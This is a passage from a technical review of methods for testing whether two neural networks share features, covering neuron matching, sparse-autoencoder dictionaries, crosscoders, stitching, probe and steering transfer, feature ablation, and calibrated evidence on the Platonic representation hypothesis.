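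Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly through the set of solutions and tracked their representational similarity analysis scores. Scores between two minimum-norm networks stayed constant, while scores involving an unconstrained network fluctuated unpredictably. Linear regression was no better as a test of function. Its R² depended mainly on which kinds of solution were compared, and was only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions.

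In a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, duplicating neurons, rescaling them or adding neurons with no outgoing weights left the outputs exactly the same. But these changes could turn a hidden layer whose geometry reflected the digit classes into one whose geometry did not.

Ordinary training may limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks need a particular geometry to be robust to random changes in the weights, but not to perform well on new data or to be robust to noisy inputs. The expected error under random weight changes grows with the size of the hidden activations and the output weights, so only the solutions that minimise both are the most robust. The ReLU network, which started from small weights, also had a geometry that reflected the classes. Two networks trained in this way are therefore less likely to get a low score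 for this reason than two networks trained with different initial scales or different penalties on large weights.

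## Testing directly for shared features

Each of the five senses of sharing features needs its own test, so anyone claiming that two networks share features has to choose a sense first. For example, copying an edit of a single neuron from one network to another requires shared neurons, while reusing a linear classifier requires only shared directions. A similarity score can help to pick which layers to compare, but the test has to compare individual features.

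### Matching neurons

If two layers have the same number of neurons, one-to-one matching looks for the order of B's neurons that brings them closest to A's:

matching distance = smallest ‖X − YP‖ over all matrices P that only reorder neurons

The Procrustes distance has the same form but allows any rotation, not just a reordering of the neurons. There are usually too many possible orders to try them all, but standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best one. If each neuron's activations have mean 0 and length 1, the best order also maximises the average correlation between paired neurons.

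One-to-one matching fails when the layers have different widths. An older solution, inspired by a 2015 study by Li, Yosinski and colleagues, pairs each neuron in A with its most correlated neuron in B, even if several neurons share a match. This favours wide layers. For example, if networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and network Z has copies of all six neurons, then X and Y each score 1 with Z but 0 with each other.

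Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed a version that avoids this problem:

1. Compute the correlation between every neuron of A and every neuron of B.
2. Give each of A's neurons an equal share of a total weight of 1, to divide among B's neurons. Each of B's neurons must also receive an equal share.
3. Choose the division that makes the sum of weight times correlation as large as possible. This sum is the score.

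When the widths are equal, the best way to divide the weight is a one-to-one matching. In the example, X scores 0.5 with Z because Z's neurons can receive only half the weight of their counterparts in X, and the other half has to go to unrelated neurons.

#### The baseline for a neuron match

Shuffling the inputs is not enough of a baseline here, because two networks that share all their directions but none of their neurons will still have some correlated neurons. For example, if one layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and another layer is a randomly rotated copy of it, each neuron's correlation with its best match in the other layer averages about 0.3.

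A better baseline is to rotate one of the networks at random and match again. Rotation leaves linear CKA and the Procrustes distance unchanged, so any drop in the matching score must come from changing the neuron axes. Khosla and Williams moved in small steps from the original axes to a random rotation. The matching score fell steadily for ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds, in both an early and a late layer, whereas it would have stayed about the same if the axes were arbitrary. It also fell between ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures, and between networks trained on different image collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

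This is good evidence that convolutional networks match neuron by neuron more closely than their shared geometry requires. But the score is an average, so a minority of well-matched neurons could raise it above the baseline. A researcher claiming that most neurons are shared should report the fraction of neurons whose match score on new inputs is higher than the same neuron's score after rotation. The result also doesn't carry over to the residual stream of a transformer, which has no privileged basis.

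Agreement between neurons depends on how the networks were built and trained. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of image models, soft matching distinguished between architectures and between supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks. A match between two copies of a model trained from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that neurons match across model families.

Khosla and Williams also compared four image models with functional MRI recordings from three visual pathways in the human brain. Linear regression gave similar scores to all pairings of model and pathway, while soft matching gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to transformers, and to the pathway associated with object recognition than to the other two. So the models could carry similar linearly readable information and still differ in the tuning of single units. Each brain unit was a small patch of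 tissue containing a great many cells, so the study did not compare model units with individual neurons.

### Matching dictionaries from separate autoencoders

Neuron matching can miss shared features that are in superposition. To test for a shared dictionary, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on each network, give both networks the same inputs, and match the dictionary elements that are active at the same time. The researcher cannot directly compare the elements' decoder vectors, which are the directions they add to the reconstructed activations, because the two activation spaces have different axes and often different widths.

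Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this approach on pairs of language models that split text into the same tokens:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the value of every element on every token.
2. Pair each element of one dictionary with the element of the other that correlates with it most.
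3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common.
4. Drop pairs in which several elements chose the same partner.
5. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in matching order and compute SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) between the two lists.
6. Repeat step 5 with random pairings as a baseline.

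Steps 3 and 4 usually left about 20% of the pairs. In step 5, each row of the matrix is a feature instead of an input as in earlier sections, so the score measures whether matched features have a similar arrangement in the two models. That score can be low even when the matched features' activations are correlated. For example, a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA of only 0.03.

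Lan and colleagues also computed the score for groups of features with related meanings. The table shows their results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, two small language models. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of the same length, which is about 0.8/√(n − 1) for n features.

| Group of features | Number | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | Unrelated lists |
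|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The matched scores are far above chance. But the last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that this SVCCA compares only one direction from each dictionary. If it compared two, random pairs would score about 0.08 for the time group and 0.24 for the emotion group. If it compares only one, the score of 0.83 would mean that the emotion features line up along one shared axis, but it would be little evidence about the rest of their arrangement.

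Unrelated elements can be paired by chance. The Gemma models in the same study processed 22,500 tokens, so an element that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice. If an unrelated element happens to be active on one of the same two tokens and nowhere else, their correlation is 0.71. Such coincidences are likely with thousands of candidates, so researchers should choose the pairs on one body of text and measure the correlations on another. Rare elements need far more text than frequent ones.

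#### Two seeds on one network

When a feature in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have missed it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often autoencoders miss features. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 elements each on the same layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted an element as shared if its encoder weights and decoder vector both matched the same element in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

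Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their dictionary elements. When nine were trained, about 35% of the elements in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 elements each shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active elements per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Autoencoders that penalise the size of their elements' values were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of elements active.

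The unmatched elements were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. If the two dictionaries had come from different networks, a researcher could easily have concluded that only one network represents this feature.

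*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a less pessimistic picture. It describes 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 elements, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most elements reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the unstable elements, which rarely reappeared, did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable elements as stable ones to compensate for the unstable elements' lower activity. Unstable elements also tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

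The two studies used different models, layers and matching rules, so neither 42% nor 75% works as a general baseline. A comparison between networks needs its own, computed as follows:

1. Train at least two autoencoders with different seeds on each network, using the settings of the main comparison.
2. Match the seeds of each network by activation correlation, with the same text, filters and threshold as in the comparison between networks.
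3. Compare the match rate between the networks with the match rates within them.

Step 2 matters because cosine similarity between decoder vectors works within one network but not between two. If the rates within and between networks come from different rules, comparing them is not very informative.

Suppose that 42% of A's elements have a match in a second dictionary for A, and 30% have a match in B's dictionary. If an autoencoder is equally likely to find a feature whether or not the networks share it, the estimated fraction of shared features is 30/42, or about 71%. That assumption is doubtful, because frequent features are easier to find and probably more likely to be shared. The estimate is therefore likely to be too high, but it is still much closer to the truth than 30%.

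Training more autoencoders can reduce the problem. The GPT-2 researchers pooled the elements of several autoencoders, kept the ones that reappeared most often and used them to start a new dictionary, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Matching pooled dictionaries would remove many of the failures caused by the seed, but it would ignore features that autoencoders find only occasionally.

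Seeds are only one source of variation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites a 2025 argument by Leask and colleagues that dictionary elements are not basic units, because they change with the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one element for dogs where a larger one has separate elements for breeds, and a one-to-one match would count most of the breeds as missing. Autoencoders can also produce elements with plausible descriptions from a transformer that has never been trained, so a convincing label on a matched pair is not evidence that the networks learned the feature. The match rate between untrained copies is a useful further baseline.

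### One dictionary for both networks

Training one dictionary on both networks removes the matching step. A crosscoder takes both networks' activations on the same input, computes one list of active elements, and reconstructs each network's activations with separate decoder vectors. An element counts as shared if its decoder vectors are long in both networks, and as exclusive to A if its decoder vector in B is close to zero. A universal sparse autoencoder computes the elements from one network's activations and reconstructs both networks' activations from them.

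Joint training can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose that a crosscoder element has the value 1 whenever its feature is present, and that the feature has strength b in one network. Many crosscoders penalise the length w of each decoder vector, so training minimises

(b − w)² + λw

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best length is w = b − λ/2, or 0 if b is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 1 in A gets a decoder length of 0.75. If the same feature has strength 0.2 in B, its length there is 0, and the crosscoder reports that B lacks it. Limiting the number of active elements instead of penalising their length avoids this shrinkage.

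A joint dictionary's limit on active elements can also make different features look shared. If network A has a feature for fur and network B has one for legs, both will be active on most photos of animals. One element with a fur direction in A and a legs direction in B reconstructs the activations on those photos almost as well as two separate elements, while using only one of the allowed active elements. The dictionary then contains an apparently shared "animal" feature that neither network has.

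Both errors are easy to check for once a researcher suspects them. If an element looks exclusive to A, one can fit a linear regression that predicts its values from B's activations and test the regression on new inputs. A high R² means B also has the direction. If an element looks shared, one can test it on inputs that separate the candidate properties, such as furry slippers and bare tables. If it responds to the slippers when computed from A's activations but to the tables when computed from B's, the networks do not share it. The second check requires a dictionary whose elements can be computed from each network's activations separately.

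### Stitching

None of these tests shows that a network uses the features. Stitching is meant to test this by running part of one network on the other's activations. The early layers of network A process an input, a trained map converts the resulting activations into the format of a layer in network B, and B's later layers complete the task. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The map is usually affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant, so that it cannot do much processing. When the stitched network is about as accurate as B, researchers have often concluded that the two layers represent similar things.

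There are two common ways to fit the map, and the choice between them matters a great deal. Task loss matching trains the map to make the stitched network's answers correct. Direct matching ignores the task and uses ordinary least squares to make the converted activations as close as possible to B's own activations on the same inputs.

#### Maps trained on the task

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They repeated the layer-matching check between seeds and added a simpler check of how often a method identifies a layer as most similar to itself.

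| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

The simpler check requires no assumption about seeds. A layer must be at least as similar to itself as to any other layer, but task loss matching often ranked a different layer higher.

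A stitching map trained on the task can produce activations that the receiving network would never produce itself. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish the receiving network's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from the identity map.

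In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to classify plain patches of colour. They then trained a map, using the colour patches, to pass the colour network's activations into the digit network. The digit network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with 99% on its own task. The colour network's activations contained no information about digits, because the patches had no digits in them.

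They then replaced the sender with random noise. They drew one random vector for each class and added noise around it to make that class's examples. These clusters reached 97% accuracy when stitched into an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 before the third residual block, and 100% from the fourth onwards. The ResNet's accuracy on its own images was 76%. Accuracy stayed below 5% when the clusters were stitched in before either of the first two blocks.

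Stitching can succeed with noise because an affine map can send any ten points in general position, in a space of at least nine dimensions, to any other ten points. If the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, the map can therefore move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This worked well, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise around each cluster enough that the clusters overlapped.

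High accuracy after task loss matching is therefore evidence that the sender separates the classes, which a linear classifier would show more simply. Low accuracy is a little more informative. Balogh and Jelasity think it can still count against functional similarity, while Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a good map. Training for longer, trying several learning rates and starting from the direct-matching solution make such a failure less likely but cannot rule it out.

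#### Stricter ways to stitch

Direct matching uses no labels, and in Balogh and Jelasity's tests it gave high accuracy only where the converted activations resembled those the receiving network normally gets. They also repeated Ding and colleagues' tests of whether a score tracks differences in what a linear classifier can read from a layer, using three image datasets and two architectures. The rank correlation with those differences ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for accuracy after direct matching, from 0.63 to 0.99 for linear CKA, and from not significant to 0.99 for Procrustes. The Procrustes result weakens the earlier case for it as the most consistent score.

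Direct matching by stitching would probably not have distinguished Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks on images where every digit has its own background colour. The best affine map would send the colour network's activations for each colour to the digit network's average activations for the matching digit, and the digit network would then classify many of the digits correctly. The difference would show up only on images that combine digits and colours at random, because stitching, like CKA, cannot distinguish features that always vary together in the inputs.

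In other cases direct matching is too strict, because it penalizes a map for failing to reproduce strong activity in B's layer even when B's later layers ignore that activity. As a compromise, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes training the map so that the stitched network reproduces B's activations from the stitched layer up to the second-to-last one. This gives less weight to directions that later layers ignore, and it penalizes a map that gets the right answer through activations unlike B's.

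Every stitching result also needs a baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitching map learns by itself. The same paper shows that a CKA-type similarity score can bound the error after stitching. So if two networks already have high CKA, a successful stitch between them is only partly new evidence that they share features.

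### Transferring probes and steering directions

Stitching moves a whole layer at once, so a successful stitch does not identify which features the networks share. A more specific test takes one feature from A and checks whether it works in B. For a linear classifier, or probe, the steps are:

1. Fit a linear map from B's activations to A's on general inputs, without using any labels for the feature.
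2. Train a probe for the feature on A's activations.
3. Apply the probe to B's converted activations, on inputs that neither earlier step used.
4. Compare the accuracy with A's own, with a probe trained directly on B, and with the same procedure on an untrained copy of B.

In the three-signal example, both networks represent edges, but only A represents colour and only B represents texture. Their CKA is 0.94, and direct tests show which of A's features B shares. The map from B to A reproduces A's edge neuron exactly, so an edge probe transfers perfectly. The best prediction of A's colour neuron from B is 0 on every image, so a transferred colour probe does no better than guessing.

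A probe can still appear to transfer only because features are correlated in the inputs. Suppose colour and texture agree in 80% of the photos used for both fitting and testing. The map would then predict colour from texture, and the colour probe would appear to transfer with 80% accuracy. On photos where the two are unrelated, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

Comparing the transferred probe with B's own probe helps explain why a transfer fails. If both probes fail, B probably lacks the information in linear form. If only the transferred probe fails, the networks share decodable information, but the map has not identified a shared direction. This could happen because the feature has so little variance that a map fitted on general inputs captures it poorly.

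A steering direction is a vector that changes a network's behaviour when added to its activations. To test whether a direction from network A works in network B, researchers fit a map from A's activations to B's, use it to convert the direction, and add the result in B. If the direction transfers, B's behaviour should change in the same way as A's, and by much more than when they add a random vector of equal length. Finding a working direction separately in each network is weaker evidence of shared features. Lan and colleagues cite research that found vectors for refusing harmful instructions across 13 language models. So each model can be steered to refuse, but the result doesn't show whether a direction from one model would work in another.

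Successful steering also does not prove that the network normally uses the direction, because pushing the activations far enough along a vector may trigger a behaviour that ordinary inputs produce in another way.

### Removing matched features from both networks

Removing a feature tests whether the network depends on it. Suppose that earlier tests have paired element i of A's dictionary with element j of B's. The researcher then does the following:

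1. For each input, subtract element i's contribution from A's activations and leave everything else in place, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
2. Record how A's output changes, for example the change in the probability of the correct answer.
3. Do the same for element j in B.
4. Correlate the two lists of changes over the inputs.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen pairs of elements that are active equally often and about equally strongly.

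In step 1, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would add reconstruction errors to the measured effect. Step 5 matters because removing any strong element tends to do more damage on difficult inputs, which would make unrelated features correlate. A match should also pass the opposite test, which replaces the value of B's element with the value of A's. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 benchmark uses ablation and substitution tests of this kind to judge methods for matching elements across seeds.

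This procedure would distinguish the twin networks in the first section, which have identical activations although one recognises cups by edges and the other by colour. Removing the edge feature changes only the answers of the twin that uses edges.

A small effect from removing one element is harder to interpret than a large one. The network may have a second copy of the feature in another layer, or several elements may carry it together, so that removing just one makes little difference. Removing groups of related elements at once reduces this risk. A feature that matters only for rare inputs will also look useless if the test contains none of them.

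### Which test supports which claim

In the table, every pass criterion is relative to a baseline, because no fixed threshold works for all layers and datasets.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The networks share neurons | One-to-one or soft matching, checked on new inputs | Most matched correlations are well above those after a random rotation | Shared directions alone produce moderate correlations |
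| They share a direction for a named feature | Linear map fitted on some inputs and tested on others, or transfer of a probe | The feature's own R² or accuracy is close to that within one network | A high average hides a missing feature, or a correlated feature stands in for it |
| They share a dictionary | Matching of separately trained autoencoders by activation correlation | The match rate is close to that of two seeds on one network | The autoencoders differ although the networks do not |
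| They share decodable information | A separate probe on each network | Both probes clearly beat probes on untrained copies | The probe uses a correlated property |
| One network can run on the other's activations | Stitching with direct matching | Accuracy is close to the receiver's, including on inputs where cues conflict | A map trained on the task invents suitable activations |
| They use the same feature | Removal of the matched feature from both | Outputs change on the same inputs, more than for random pairs of equal activity | Other copies of the feature hide the effect |

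#### An example: Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B

Lan and colleagues report both a similarity score and a feature-level match for one pair of layers, layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. These two Google language models have different widths, but each layer had a dictionary of 16,384 elements. After matching and filtering, the SVCCA between the decoder vectors was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004.

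The score of 0.70 covers only the pairs that survived the filters, so it does not show that the two models share most of their features. Across the main experiments, between 10% and 30% of the pairs survived, and a typical share of 20% would be about 3,300 of the 16,384 elements. The SVCCA score is also much higher than the RSA score. SVCCA may again reflect a single axis, as in the Pythia table, whereas RSA compares the distances between all the paired features. The RSA score is far above chance but low, which means that those distances agree only weakly.

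The evidence for a shared dictionary therefore shows that some features match and that their arrangement is more similar than chance, but not what fraction of features the models share. The filters removed elements that respond to punctuation, which the models may well share, and the remaining pairs came from only 22,500 tokens, so some may be coincidences. A baseline comparing autoencoders trained on the same layer with different random seeds would help. A 20% match between models could mean little sharing if two seeds matched 80% of the time, or a great deal if they matched 25%. This baseline would require training new autoencoders because, according to Paulo and Belrose, the public Gemma autoencoders all used the same seed.

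The claim that the two layers share neurons is not meaningful here, because both are in the residual stream. Testing for shared directions would require a regression between their activations, because the published scores compare dictionaries instead, and only for selected elements. To test for shared use, a researcher could remove each of a few hundred surviving pairs from both models and compare the changes in the predicted next token. The two models split text into the same tokens, so their outputs can be compared directly. Until someone has done this, the result supports only the claim that the two layers contain many features that respond to the same words, not that the models compute their answers from the same features.

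## What similarity scores show about the Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes, on the basis of similarity scores, that neural networks trained with different objectives and data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Under this hypothesis, the representations of a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text should become more alike as both models grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows, which correspond here to images and texts.

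Huh and colleagues describe a network's representation by its kernel, the uncentred Gram matrix. Two networks are aligned if their kernels are similar, so convergence means that networks increasingly represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. This definition does not involve neurons, directions or dictionary elements.

The Platonic representation hypothesis claims that capable networks all represent the world in a similar way, which earlier work called the Anna Karenina scenario, and that this shared representation reflects the reality that produced the data. A similarity score between two networks can test only the first claim, because they could also score as similar if both had learned the same distorted picture of the world from the internet.

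### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues measured alignment with the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, which is the average overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in the two networks. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and grouped the models by performance on a range of other visual tasks. Models in the strongest groups were more similar to one another than models in the weakest groups were.

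Comparing vision models with language models requires paired inputs, because a text-only model cannot process a photograph. Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia and their captions, so each row of one activation matrix represented an image and the same row of the other represented its caption. Language models that predicted text better tended to align more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Alignment was higher for CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, and fell when these models were fine-tuned to classify images. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

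Even so, the image–text scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. With k = 10, a caption and its image shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated networks on 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues describe the representations as similar but not the same, and leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

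### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence, in an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each type of data, such as images or text, records every event in its own way, and different events always produce different records.
2. A network learns to tell pairs of records that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. This is called contrastive learning.
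3. The best solution makes the inner product of two records equal to their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. For records a and b, this quantity is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together.
4. Because each event has exactly one record of each type, the probabilities are the same for images and text. Both networks therefore learn the same kernel, up to a constant.

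Suppose snow and skis each make up 10% of records, and 5% of nearby pairs are snow and skis. Chance would give 1%, so the pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. An image network and a text network would both learn this value.

The argument predicts much more similarity than a neighbour score of 0.16. Centring removes the constant, so the two networks would have a linear CKA of 1. They would therefore share directions on these events, though possibly no neurons.

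Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one records of the world, and real data do not meet this condition. The caption "a red car" fits many photographs, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that for such data, alignment will rise to a limit set by the information the inputs share and by the networks' capacity. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did increase alignment between language and vision models. They also found that how often colours occur together, in images or in text, gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. This supports the proposed mechanism for colour, a property with only a few dimensions.

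Three less formal arguments cover networks outside the idealised world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have dissimilar representations, which weakens the first two arguments. The case therefore depends heavily on the third.

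*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that representations cannot converge to reality or to a probability distribution over events, because neither is a representation. This objection works against the slogan, but less well against the idealised argument, in which representations converge to a specific kernel. Huh and colleagues offer that kernel as only one candidate, and according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what networks are converging to.

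### What remains after calibration

For *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the image–text comparison with a correction for chance. They used 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models, each matching a language model from one of three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with a vision model from one of five. Two of the vision families were versions of CLIP, which had already learned from text. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and calibrated it against shuffled image–text pairings.

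The correction matters because more capable language models tend to be wider, and some layers in this study had eight neurons per input. For unrelated Gaussian activations, the chance level of CKA between a vision layer with 768 neurons and a language layer is about 0.46 if the language layer has 1,024 neurons and about 0.62 if it has 8,192. Chance levels are lower in real layers, but the raw score can still rise with model size even if the representations aren't converging.

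For each score, the researchers computed the correlation between alignment and the language models' capability ranking.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA, a version of CKA limited to near neighbours | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

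The calibrated correlations for CKA and Procrustes are lower, at 0.45 and 0.39. The study included 12 language models, and with 12 independent data points a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so these values are compatible with a weak trend or with none. They also describe only how alignment changes with capability. Two networks can score well above chance on CKA without becoming more similar as they grow.

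The neighbour score kept its trend, so models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours. But they did not agree on how far apart those neighbours are, and RBF CKA with a narrow kernel, which compares only short distances, showed no alignment after calibration. Results for video and text were similar, although the neighbour score rose clearly with language-model capability only for the two larger sizes of video model.

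Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two networks with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the other way round. They consider earlier reports of convergence compatible with their results. They caution that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so calibrated scores can provide evidence for or against convergence but cannot prove it.

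### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

In a small, varied collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million image–text pairs.

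| Collection searched | Neighbour score, k = 10 | Neighbour score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times the chance level for a collection of that size, so the two models are clearly related. Searching more inputs does not fully explain the decline between image and text models, because pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In a large collection, a vision model may match a photo of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car.

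The image–text score remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Among a million pairs, better language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement is coarse and amounts to broad categories. They also consider the local agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis coarse, because it was measured with ten neighbours out of 1,024.

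Their second test used ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement among vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on representational similarity analysis, which compares the ordering of all pairwise distances. Scores rose with caption length only up to about 100 to 250 words.

The difference between the two scores comes from a few strong directions. Representational similarity analysis gave 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of each model, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Agreement between models of the same type stayed flat as the researchers added directions, so the weaker directions contain more than noise. A high CKA between an image model and a text model may therefore reflect as few as three shared directions.

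The results for fine structure are more mixed. Within a single ImageNet class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% over all images. If vision and language models differed mainly in fine detail, we would expect the percentage to be lower within a class.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend predicted the alignment of newer language models. They evaluated 55 models with the original 1,024 pairs. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the newer models' own average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on a measure of text prediction, the trend partly continued (R² of 0.30 and 0.49, respectively).

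This levelling off does not refute the hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues had predicted a limit when inputs share little information, and the Wikipedia captions are short. But it makes the rising line in the 2024 data weak evidence that image and text models will eventually have the same representation. The levelling off with detailed captions is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, although even 500 words leave out much of what a photograph shows.

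The neighbour score is also a limited test of convergence because a low score can come from how the data are paired as well as from different representations. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset that pairs each image with several captions and each caption with several images. The score fell as they added alternative pairings, even though the models had not changed. An image's nearest neighbours were then often other images for the same caption, while a caption's neighbours were captions for other images.

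Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 critiques, though Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements.

### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences, using the same 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 model pairs. It builds a global score that ignores exact distances, based on each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

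After calibration, this score was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models agree on which inputs are related at both global and local scales.

The score does not support so strong a conclusion. A minimum spanning tree contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with it would otherwise shorten the tree. Two inputs can be each other's nearest neighbour and share a link, so at least half of the tree's links connect nearest neighbours. The global score is therefore largely a neighbour score with k = 1, and some of the correlation of 0.968 follows from how the score is defined. The result does not show that models agree on how distant groups of inputs are arranged.

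Their second test is more informative. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they counted a shared neighbour or link fully only if its length was the same in both models. A parameter τ set the strictness of this requirement. The table shows how much of each score remained and the weight the formula gives to a link whose length differs by 10%.

| τ | Weight of a link that differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
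|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

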